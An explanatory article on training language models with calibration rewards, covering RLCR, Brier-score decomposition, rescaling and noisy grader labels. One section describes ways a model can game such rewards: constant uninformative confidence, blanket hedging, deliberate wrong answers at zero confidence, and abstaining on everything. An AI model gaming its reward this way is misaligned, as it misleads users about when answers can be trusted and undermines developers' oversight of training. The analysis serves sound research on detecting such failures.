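# Uninformative confidence as a way to satisfy calibration rewards

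## What a calibration reward asks of a model

A calibration reward is a training signal that depends on how well a language model's stated confidence matches whether its answers are right. Developers use it in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. They hope the model will learn to give users an answer together with a usable probability that the answer is correct. But a model can earn much of the reward by stating probabilities that carry no information about the particular answer.

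### Why a reward for correctness is not enough

The usual reward for training a model to reason is a binary correctness label, z. A grader compares the answer with a reference and sets z to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that it treats a lucky guess the same as a well-founded answer, and an admission of ignorance the same as an error. A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gets a higher average reward by guessing (0.1) than by declining to answer (0).

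Benchmarks create the same incentive. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues found in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that most popular evaluations score answers only as right or wrong. One of their examples is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

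A binary reward does not depend on how confident the model sounds, but confidence still rises during training. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with a correctness-only reward. On a set of competition problems, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Accuracy also improved, but it stayed below confidence. Their measure of overconfidence, which counts only the groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

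One remedy is to penalize wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, answering is worthwhile only above a 50% chance of being right, and a penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 75%. But a fixed penalty sets the same threshold for every user, and users differ in how much an error matters to them. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up acronym, which does little harm, with a wrong capacity limit for a lift. If the model gives a probability with its answer, users can set their own thresholds for acting on it.

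### Stated confidence and how to measure it

Stated confidence, c, is the probability a model gives, as a number or in words, that its own answer is correct. Papers usually call it verbalized confidence. Eliciting it takes little more than an instruction. Each question in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a multiple-choice test, ends with a request for a letter from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100, where 25 means a blind guess among the four options. Damani and colleagues have the model write its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and then a number between 0 and 1. Because the number comes last, it can depend on everything the model has written.

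Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states a confidence of 0.9 on 50 of them and gets 45 right. It states 0.3 on the other 50 and gets 15 right.

| Term | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of answers that are correct over the whole set | 60 of 100, or 0.60 |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and frequency | Perfect: 45 of 50 is 0.9, and 15 of 50 is 0.3 |
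| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Average gap between confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers into bins by confidence | 0 (a model that stated 0.9 every time would get 0.30) |
| Brier score | Mean squared difference between stated confidence and correctness label; lower is better | 0.15 |
| AUROC | Chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, ties counting half | 0.81 |
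| Coverage | Share of questions whose answers the user keeps | 0.50, for a user who keeps only answers above 0.5 |

AUROC measures discrimination, the degree to which right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. The example has 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,575 of them and ties in 750. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.81. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination.

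Coverage is a measure used in selective prediction, which means keeping only the answers whose confidence passes a threshold and handing the rest to someone else. With a threshold of 0.5, the user of this model keeps 50 answers, of which 5 are wrong. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) pairs coverage with selective risk, the error rate among the answers kept. Here the selective risk is 10%, compared with an error rate of 40% over the full set. Raising the threshold typically lowers both coverage and selective risk, so neither is very informative without the other.

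### Why the Brier score rewards the true probability

A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the probability it believes. The Brier score is one, and the proof is short. Let p be the true probability that an answer is right. The expected squared error of stating c is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = c^2 - 2pc + p$$

$$= (c-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The stated number c affects only the squared gap (c−p)², because p(1−p) does not contain c. The squared gap is zero only when c equals p. When p = 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.30 for stating 1.0.

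Many reasonable-looking penalties fail this test. If the penalty is the absolute difference between c and z, an answer with a 0.7 chance of being correct receives an average penalty of 0.42 at a stated confidence of 0.7 but only 0.30 at 1.0, so this penalty would train a model to exaggerate its confidence.

The remainder, p(1−p), comes from real uncertainty, and no choice of stated confidence removes it. ConfidenceBench uses it as a baseline. Someone who guesses at random among four options and states a confidence of 0.25 has an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Over a set of questions, the Brier score splits further into parts for calibration and resolution. Resolution is how far the accuracy of groups with different stated confidence departs from the base rate.

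### The RLCR reward

Damani and colleagues put the two pieces together in Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards, or RLCR. The reward is the correctness label minus the squared confidence error:

$$R = z - (c-z)^2.$$

| | Stated confidence 0.9 | Stated confidence 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Wrong answer | −0.81 | −0.25 |

Raising the stated confidence from 0.5 to 0.9 gains 0.24 if the answer is right and loses 0.56 if it is wrong. This raises the expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 70%.

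A model cannot do better by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence, even though this removes the confidence error. For an answer with probability p of being right and stated confidence c, the expected reward is p² − (c−p)², which is p² when c equals p. An answer with a 60% chance of being right therefore earns 0.36 on average with calibrated confidence, while a deliberate error at confidence zero earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove more generally that the calibrated confidence maximises expected reward for any given answer, and that among calibrated answers the one most likely to be right earns the most. The guarantee needs a bounded scoring rule, so it does not hold for the logarithmic score, which is proper but unbounded.

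The theorem is reassuring about where the optimum lies, but the reward gives a model the least incentive to try on the hardest questions. Because p² is nearly flat close to zero, an honest attempt at a question with a 10% chance of success has an expected reward only 0.01 higher than giving up.

### One step of training

Most of this work trains the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model samples several responses to the same question, each with its own reasoning, answer and stated confidence. The trainer computes a reward for each response, then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the response's advantage. GRPO raises the probability of the text in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it in responses with a negative advantage, while limiting how far a single step can go.

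The four cells of the payoff table, treated as a group of four responses, have an average reward of 0.17. The right answer gets an advantage of 1.12 at 0.9 confidence and 0.79 at 0.5, while the wrong answer gets −1.34 at 0.9 and −0.57 at 0.5. The model becomes more likely to produce the right answers, especially the confident one, and less likely to produce the confident error.

Each response's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the rest of its group. If all the responses to a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The training step also can't reinforce a confidence value that no response in the group contained. Damani and colleagues sampled 32 responses per question and left out the division by the standard deviation because they thought this might help with extreme miscalibration.

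### What RLCR achieved

*Beyond Binary Rewards* appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Its main experiment trains Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. The experimenters removed one of the two needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third.

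On HotpotQA, the model trained for correctness alone reached 63.0% accuracy with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, meaning its confidence did not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. RLCR reached 62.1% accuracy with an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69. Across six datasets outside the training domain, RLCR had an ECE of 0.21 and an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.46 and 0.50 for the correctness-only model. In this experiment, the reward therefore made confidence moderately informative, in addition to lowering its average toward the average accuracy.

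The same results also show that good calibration and good discrimination don't always go together. In a second experiment, on mathematics, RLCR and a separately trained confidence classifier both had an ECE of 0.10, but the classifier's AUROC was 0.78 and RLCR's was 0.67. On HotpotQA, the average probability the correctness-trained model assigned to the words of its answer had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's, but a very poor ECE of 0.36.

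Most later work on the problem builds on RLCR or challenges it. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the reward and adds a confidence estimate for the reasoning process. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to rewards in which the bonus for a right answer varies with the stated confidence. Ma and colleagues dispute that RLCR improves calibration without reducing accuracy. In their experiments on Qwen3-8B, RLCR lowered calibration error, but its average accuracy on mathematics was 4.3% below that of their own method, which rewards the reasoning and the confidence separately.

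The most important objection for the user comes from Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They also trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, and ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. They used mathematics problems, but Damani and colleagues had reported a better AUROC on mathematics too, so the subject matter alone probably does not explain the disagreement. Before training, Qwen3-8B stated nearly all its confidence as one of a few high values, which may explain it. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) goes further and, instead of training the written number by reward, reads confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens.

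### Four ways to earn the reward and inform nobody

The simplest way to satisfy a calibration reward with uninformative confidence is to state the same confidence every time. If the model in the 100-question example always stated 0.6, its ECE would still be 0, but its AUROC would drop to 0.5. *CALIBER* (2026), which studies confidence given before and after reasoning, warns that ECE alone can mislead for this reason. The RLCR reward is higher for the informative model, though not by much. On those questions, it would average 0.27 for a model that always states 0.9, 0.36 for one that always states 0.6, and 0.45 for the informative model. Switching from a constant 0.9 to a constant 0.6 would therefore achieve half of the improvement available from becoming informative.

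A model can also express uninformative confidence in words, by hedging on every answer so that its hedges don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training image captioning, penalizes captions that try to game the judge by overusing words like "possibly" and "appears". Each hedge beyond a quota set by the caption's length multiplies the reward by about 0.905. Even without training that rewards hedging, hedges are a weak sign that an answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, which gives an AUROC of only 0.56.

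If the reward consists of the Brier score alone, a model can maximize it by deliberately answering wrong with confidence zero. Such an answer receives no penalty, while an honest attempt with a 60% chance of success, reported at 60% confidence, receives an average penalty of 0.24. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, and they include abstentions that the grader marks as wrong. RLCR includes a correctness term to remove this incentive.

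A model can earn more reward by abstaining on anything hard when an abstention scores higher than an error. *KARL* (2026) describes training with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, in which models often ended up abstaining on every question. Coverage is then zero, and selective risk is undefined, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes, so the failure is easy to spot. Partial abstention can look like progress. If the model in the example declined the 50 questions on which it stated 0.3, its error rate on the rest would fall from 40% to 10%, but its user would lose 15 correct answers.

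## Why calibrated confidence can tell the reader nothing

A model that always states its average accuracy is calibrated but uninformative. Meteorologists met the same problem in rain forecasts decades ago. They split a forecaster's score into two parts, one measuring how closely each stated probability matches how often it rained on the days given that forecast, and the other measuring how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. The same split works for stated confidence, with "this answer is correct" in place of "it will rain tomorrow".

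### Murphy's decomposition

Take all the answers that share a stated confidence $c_k$. Let $w_k$ be their share of the whole set and $a_k$ the fraction of them that are right. By the same algebra that shows the Brier score to be proper, the average squared error in this group is $(c_k-a_k)^2 + a_k(1-a_k)$. Over all the groups, the Brier score is therefore

$$B = \sum_k w_k (c_k-a_k)^2 + \sum_k w_k\, a_k(1-a_k).$$

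The first sum is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Forecasters call it reliability, which is confusing because lower is better and a calibrated model has a reliability of zero. The second sum depends only on which answers the model grouped together, not on the numbers it stated.

One more step brings in the base rate, $b$. The average of $a_k^2$ equals $b^2$ plus the variance of $a_k$ around $b$, so

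$$\sum_k w_k\, a_k(1-a_k) = b(1-b) - \sum_k w_k (a_k-b)^2.$$

The term $b(1-b)$ is the uncertainty, which depends only on how often the model is right. The sum after the minus sign is the resolution, the variance of accuracy from group to group. Altogether,

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published this three-part version in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). ECE closely resembles the reliability term, but it uses absolute gaps instead of squared ones and has no counterpart to resolution.

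The 100-question example has a base rate of 0.6, so its uncertainty is 0.24 whatever the model states. Here are five ways of stating confidence on the same 100 answers:

| Confidence on the 50 answers with 90% accuracy | Confidence on the 50 with 30% accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
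| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The constant 0.6 and the informative 0.9 and 0.3 have the same ECE, and the whole difference between their Brier scores is resolution.

The total Brier score can also mislead. A model that states 1.0 and 0.8 is badly overconfident, and its score of 0.28 is worse than the constant's 0.24. But it separates the two halves as well as the calibrated model does, and a user who learned to read 0.8 as 0.3 would lose no information. Resolution can mislead because it ignores direction. The last model in the table is more confident on the half it gets right less often, yet it still has a resolution of 0.09. The reversal is visible in its AUROC of 0.19.

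Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that all the terms can be computed from three Brier scores: the model's own score, its score after replacing each stated value with the accuracy observed at that value, and the score of the constant base rate. For the model that states 1.0 and 0.8, these are 0.28, 0.15 and 0.24. Reliability is 0.28 − 0.15 = 0.13, and resolution is 0.24 − 0.15 = 0.09. The method needs a fair number of answers at each stated value. If every answer had a different confidence, each group would contain one answer with an accuracy of 0 or 1, and the computed resolution would be the maximum of 0.24 even if the confidences were random numbers.

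### What a user can do with the number

Suppose a user can check any answer at a cost of 1, and a check always finds the error. An error that slips through costs L. If the stated confidence c is accurate, leaving an answer unchecked costs (1−c)L on average, so checking pays whenever c is below 1 − 1/L. The total cost over the 100 questions is then:

| Cost of a missed error | User checks answers below | Model always states 0.9 | Model always states 0.6 | Model states 0.9 or 0.3 |
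|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 160 | 100 | 70 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

When confidence is constant, a user who checks every answer below a chosen threshold checks either all of them or none. If the model always reports 0.6, a user with a threshold of 0.5 accepts all 40 errors, and a user with a threshold of 0.75 checks all 100 answers, including the 60 that were right. With the informative model, both users check 50 answers and catch 35 of the 40 errors. A user who only has time for 50 checks must choose them at random when confidence is constant, and finds 20 errors on average.

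Informative confidence doesn't help users whose threshold is below 0.3 or above 0.9, because they treat all the answers alike with either model. The value of a given resolution therefore depends on the user's threshold.

Calibration also has value here. When a missed error carries a loss of 4, a user who believes a constant confidence of 0.9 checks nothing and loses 160, while one who believes a constant 0.6 checks everything and loses 100. Foster and Hart (2026) prove a general version of this in *Proper Calibeating*. Any decision problem defines a proper scoring rule in which the penalty for a forecast is the loss from the action that would look best if the forecast were true. The calibration part of that score equals the user's regret, which is the extra loss compared with choosing the best single action for each stated value in hindsight. The regret here is 60 for the constant 0.9 and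 zero for both calibrated models.

Calibration protects users from acting on a wrong confidence score. But if the mix of questions is stable, stating the model's accuracy once in the documentation would protect them just as well as printing 0.6 after every answer. The further reduction, from 100 to 70, comes only from distinguishing answers that are more likely to be correct from those that are less likely.

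### The older argument about forecasters

DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, describe a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every day. They call this forecaster well calibrated but "clearly useless". They compare calibrated forecasters by their refinement. Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if some randomised rule could turn A's forecasts into calibrated forecasts with the same distribution as B's, without any other information about the weather.

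Anyone can turn the informative model into the constant one by replacing its confidence on each of the 100 questions with 0.6. Replacing only a random half would keep the calibration perfect and cut the resolution from 0.09 to 0.045. No rule can turn the constant model into the informative one, because a constant 0.6 doesn't show which confidences to raise and which to lower. The constant forecaster is the least refined of all calibrated forecasters, and the most refined one always says 0 or 1 and is always right.

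Refinement doesn't rank every pair of forecasters, and when it doesn't, which one scores better depends on the scoring rule. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated series of forecasts, one of which does at least as well as the other on the Brier score but worse on the spherical score, which is also proper. Two proper calibration rewards can therefore favour different kinds of information.

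A badly calibrated forecaster can also be more useful than a well-calibrated one. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, compares two stock analysts. When Analyst A gives a 20% chance of a price rise, prices rise 20% of the time, and when A says 70%, they rise 70% of the time. When Analyst B says 20%, prices always rise, and when B says 70%, they never do. B is terribly calibrated, but an investor with a record of B's forecasts could make a fortune by doing the opposite of what they suggest. Yates thought psychologists studied calibration so much partly because a calibration plot close to the diagonal "just looks right".

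A forecaster can pass a calibration test without even knowing the base rate. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster who can randomise can bring stated probabilities and observed frequencies arbitrarily close together on any sequence of events. Randomising is essential because an adversary who could predict each forecast could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every stated probability would then be off by at least 50 percentage points. If the forecaster randomises, the adversary can't work out the forecasts in advance.

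The theorem assumes that the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast. A deployed language model usually gets no such feedback, so it couldn't run the procedure. But correctness labels provide plenty of feedback during training, and a model that answers a stable mix of questions only needs to learn its average accuracy from them to be calibrated.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, conclude that anyone testing experts should use the Brier score and not calibration alone. In their example, it rains every other day. A forecast of 50% every day has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.25. A forecast of 75% on wet days and 25% on dry ones has imperfect calibration but a much better Brier score of 0.0625. The second forecast also separates wet days from dry ones perfectly, so it is easy to repair by changing 75% to 100% and 25% to 0%. Foster and Hart prove that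 a similar repair works for any forecaster. Each forecast is replaced with the average outcome on the earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same number. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the part due to miscalibration, and it requires no knowledge of the weather.

### What rescaling can and cannot fix

Developers make a similar repair to language models. They collect a few hundred answers labeled as correct or incorrect, fit a formula that maps stated confidence to accuracy, and apply it to all later answers. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, studied how much this helps. The experiment covered eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions).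 Each of the 22 model-test pairs had 200 questions for fitting the formula.

The main method was Platt scaling, which converts the confidence to log-odds, multiplies by a slope, adds a constant and converts back. The fitted slope was positive in all 22 pairs, so rescaling did not change how the answers ranked by confidence. If a user keeps every answer above 0.7 on the new scale, some threshold on the old scale keeps exactly the same answers. Shen proves that AUROC and the available combinations of coverage and error rate therefore stay the same.

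In the 100-question example, rescaling can turn confidences of 1.0 and 0.8 into 0.9 and 0.3, which lowers ECE from 0.30 to zero and gives the user numbers they can take literally. Rescaling can only turn a constant 0.9 into another constant, at best 0.6, which also has an ECE of zero.

Most of Shen's pairs look more like the constant. These six span the range:

| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before and after |
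|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B, ARC | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.030 | 0.516 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, ARC | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.022 | 0.522 |
| Llama3.2-3B, TruthfulQA | 41.6% | 0.425 | 0.036 | 0.468 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ARC | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.015 | 0.554 |
| Gemma3-12B, ARC | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.509 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.655 |

Across all 22 pairs, AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. When the original confidence is almost unrelated to correctness, the fitted slope is close to zero, and the formula maps every value into a narrow band around the base rate.

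The larger models had a lower ECE even before rescaling, and Shen found that this was because they were more accurate. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 in every pair, whatever the size of the model, so calibration improved as accuracy rose towards the confidence that the models already stated. The lower ECE therefore doesn't show that larger models know more about their own errors.

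Some rescaling methods do worse than Platt scaling. Temperature scaling only divides the log-odds by a constant, so it can't move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it. If a model always states more than 0.5 and is right less than half the time, some miscalibration has to remain. This limit affected eight of the 22 pairs. Isotonic regression fits a step function that gives neighbouring values the same output. Its ECE was about as good as Platt scaling's, but it reduced the average number of distinct confidence values from 20.2 to 5.3. In the worst cases only one value remained, so every answer received the same confidence.

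Shen also used a statistical bound on the 200 labelled questions to check which pairs could safely answer without human review at an error rate of at most 20%. Only three of the 22 pairs passed. Two were the larger Qwen models on ARC, where the overall error rates were only 8% and 12%, so the system could keep nearly every answer and confidence hardly mattered. The third, Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, was the only pair where stated confidence helped sort the answers under this test. It kept 43.6% of the answers with an error rate of 14.2%, compared with 21.5% over all the questions.

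In a note on forecast verification, Zhu and Ebert give the general rule that statistical correction can always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution. A low ECE is therefore a weak achievement for a calibration reward, since a two-parameter formula fitted to 200 labelled questions would often have produced one without reinforcement learning. Training could still have an advantage if its calibration carried over to new tasks, because calibration from rescaling often doesn't. When Shen chose thresholds on ARC and used them on TruthfulQA, all five models tested exceeded the 20% error limit before rescaling, one by 30.6 percentage points.

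### Three signals with similar calibration error

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares stated confidence with two other ways of estimating whether a model is right. The experiments used five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters and six sets of factual and mathematical questions. To state its confidence, the model chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", which the experimenters converted to probabilities. The other two estimates came from a probe, which is a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations before it answers, and from the agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question.

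They had predicted that sampling agreement would have the best calibration and stated confidence the worst, but the data didn't support this. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.037 for the probe and 0.043 for sampling agreement, and the gap between best and worst was within the statistical error.

Those pooled figures come from different sets of questions, because not every signal was available for every answer. Stated confidence covered about 1,200 answers, and the other two covered about 2,400 each. The fairer comparison uses the 842 answers that had all three signals:

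| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

On the same answers, ECE ranks the signals in the opposite order from resolution and the Brier score. Sampling agreement has twice the resolution of stated confidence but nearly twice the calibration error. The base rate was 28%, so a constant forecast of 0.28 would have a Brier score of 0.202. Stated confidence improves on that by only 0.031. Ghosh and colleagues attribute its low ECE to its values clustering near the base rate.

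Even the 0.032 probably makes stated confidence look more informative than it is. The study rescaled the signals separately for each combination of model and question set, and some combinations were much harder than others. Separate formulas give the harder combinations lower values overall, which adds information that was never in the models' own statements. Shen's proof doesn't rule this out, since it covers a single formula for all the answers. Rescaling raised the correlation between stated confidence and the probe from 0.09 to 0.83, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute mostly to differences in difficulty.

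The matched answers cover only 10 of the 30 combinations, all from one family of small models, and none of the models had been trained with a calibration reward. So the study is good evidence that choosing a signal by ECE can lead to the wrong choice, but it doesn't show how often training produces uninformative confidence. Sampling agreement also takes about ten times as much compute.

### Why a proper score doesn't prevent this

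Calibration rewards such as RLCR use the Brier score, not ECE. The Brier score includes resolution, so a model that states the same confidence for every answer earns less reward than it could, unless it has no usable information about which of its answers are right. The same holds for other strictly proper scores. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) shows that every such score splits into reliability, resolution and uncertainty, and that a better-informed forecaster always gets at least as much resolution.

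What matters in training, though, is also how much the information pays. The average RLCR reward is accuracy minus the Brier score, so with accuracy fixed, any fall in the Brier score raises the reward by the same amount. In the 100-question example, lowering a constant 0.9 to 0.6 was worth as much as then becoming informative. But the extra gain from telling answers apart equals the resolution, which shrinks with the square of the difference in accuracy, while the gain from lowering the constant stays the same:

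| Accuracy in the two halves | AUROC | Gain from lowering a constant 0.9 to 0.6 | Extra gain from separating the halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 30% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 80% and 40% | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 70% and 50% | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

RLCR's AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA is close to the middle row, where lowering average confidence is worth more than twice as much as being informative. The imbalance grows when the model starts out more overconfident. On the 842 matched answers from Ghosh and colleagues, a model that always stated 0.9 would have a reliability penalty of 0.38, about twelve times the resolution of the stated confidence they measured. That starting point isn't extreme, since 87% of the replies were 90 or higher when they asked for a number from 0 to 100.

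Gaining resolution is also harder than lowering average confidence, because the model has to connect its stated confidence to something about the particular answer rather than make the same change on every question. The reward could therefore rise by most of the available amount while the confidence remained as uninformative as before. This is one reason some researchers reward selective prediction directly.

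People showed the same pattern in a 1980 experiment that Yates discusses. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave them detailed feedback on their probability judgments, mostly about factual questions. Their calibration generally improved, but their resolution stayed about the same. Yates points out that a general shift in everyone's numbers could have produced the improvement. The experiment doesn't show that resolution can't be trained, because the participants had heard little or nothing about how to interpret their resolution scores. But Yates doubts that feedback alone would raise resolution much, and thinks forecasters would have to use different information or use the information they had differently.

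## Checking the correctness labels before training on them

A model trained with a calibration reward learns to predict whether the grader will mark its answer correct, because the grader supplies the correctness labels. If the grader makes mistakes, the confidence that earns the most reward is no longer the probability that the answer is right. Developers who then compute ECE and AUROC with the same grader won't see the problem.

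### Where the labels go wrong

A label can be wrong because the reference answer is wrong, or because the grader misjudges whether the model's answer matches it. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes this distinction and notes that engineering can often fix grader errors. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies and collected measurements of both kinds of error. In one sample of database-query questions, 62% had annotation errors. Wrong reference solutions affect 11% of HumanEval, a popular programming test.

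Rule-based checkers standardize the notation of the final answer and compare it with the reference. Their most common error is rejecting correct answers. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers. Acceptance rates also depend heavily on the checker's settings. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference.

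A language model used as a grader can usually tell that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number, but such graders tend to accept too many wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one model grader accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers there and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Some model graders even approve a response that is just a single colon. One exception is AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

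A model grader might also give credit for an answer that hedges between candidates, such as "1912 or possibly 1913". Gupta and Joshi report no error rate for this, so developers would have to look for it in their own data.

### What the model learns to report

Let a be the share of right answers that the grader rejects, and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. An answer with a true probability p of being right then receives the label 1 with probability

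$$(1-a)p + b(1-p) = b + (1-a-b)p.$$

The Brier score is proper, so a model earns the most reward by reporting the probability that its answer will be labeled correct. If 10% of correct answers are labeled wrong (a = 0.10) and 2% of wrong answers are labeled correct (b = 0.02), the best report is 0.81 when the true probability of being correct is 0.90, and 0.28 when it is 0.30. Even an answer that is certainly right is labeled correct only 90% of the time, so the best report never exceeds 0.90.

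This matters to users with strict thresholds. Suppose a missed error is as bad as 8 checks, so that checking is worthwhile below a confidence of 0.875. In the 100-question example, a user of the informative model would accept the answers at 0.9 and check the rest. The checks and missed errors together would be as bad as 90 checks. If noisy labels had lowered 0.9 to 0.81, the same user would check all 100 answers.

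Noise also reduces the reward for being informative. It multiplies all differences between reports by 1−a−b, so it multiplies resolution, which is a variance, by the square of that factor. Here the square is 0.88², or 0.77, and the informative model's resolution falls from 0.09 to 0.07. The grader's base rate also drops from 0.60 to 0.55, so the gain from lowering a constant 0.9 to the base rate rises from 0.09 to 0.12. Lowering average confidence then increases the reward nearly twice as much as separating right from wrong answers.

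A reward for correctness alone is much less affected by this kind of noise. As long as a + b is below 1, a right answer still gets a higher average reward than a wrong one, so the noise weakens the signal but doesn't change which answer is best. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), training on programming tasks reached a peak average reward of 0.892 when the grader made each kind of error 5% of the time and 0.869 when it made each 30% of the time, with one run per setting. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise.

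Those results don't justify using the same labels in a calibration reward. With a and b both at 0.40, the best confidence to report would be 0.58 for an answer with a true probability of 0.9 and 0.46 for one at 0.3, which would leave only 4% of the resolution.

### When noise raises confidence

People often say that noisy labels make a model underconfident. That is true only of answers whose probability of being right is above b/(a+b). The shift from the true probability to the best report is

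$$(a+b)\left(\frac{b}{a+b} - p\right),$$

which is negative above that point and positive below it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same result for the accuracy that a model grader reports. Their example grader rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones, so it overstates any accuracy below 75% and understates any accuracy above it.

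Here is the effect for the invented error rates above and for three of the graders in Gupta and Joshi's survey, assuming that each grader's errors depend only on whether the answer is right:

| Grader | a | b | 0.9 becomes | 0.3 becomes | Noise raises confidence below | Share of resolution left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0.104 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.27 | never | 0.80 |
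| Model grader, MATH-500 | 0.162 | 0.336 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.392 | 0.020 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

When answer-matching rules make mistakes, they usually reject right answers, because a right answer can be written in many ways and a wrong one rarely matches the reference by accident. The crossing point is therefore close to zero, and average confidence goes down.

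Model graders often have the opposite problem. The one in the table would raise the base rate in the 100-question example from 0.60 to 0.64, and training on its labels would raise confidence most on the answers least likely to be right. A developer who switched from rules to this grader to fix underconfidence could end up with a model that is overconfident on the questions where users most need a warning.

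### Errors that depend on the question

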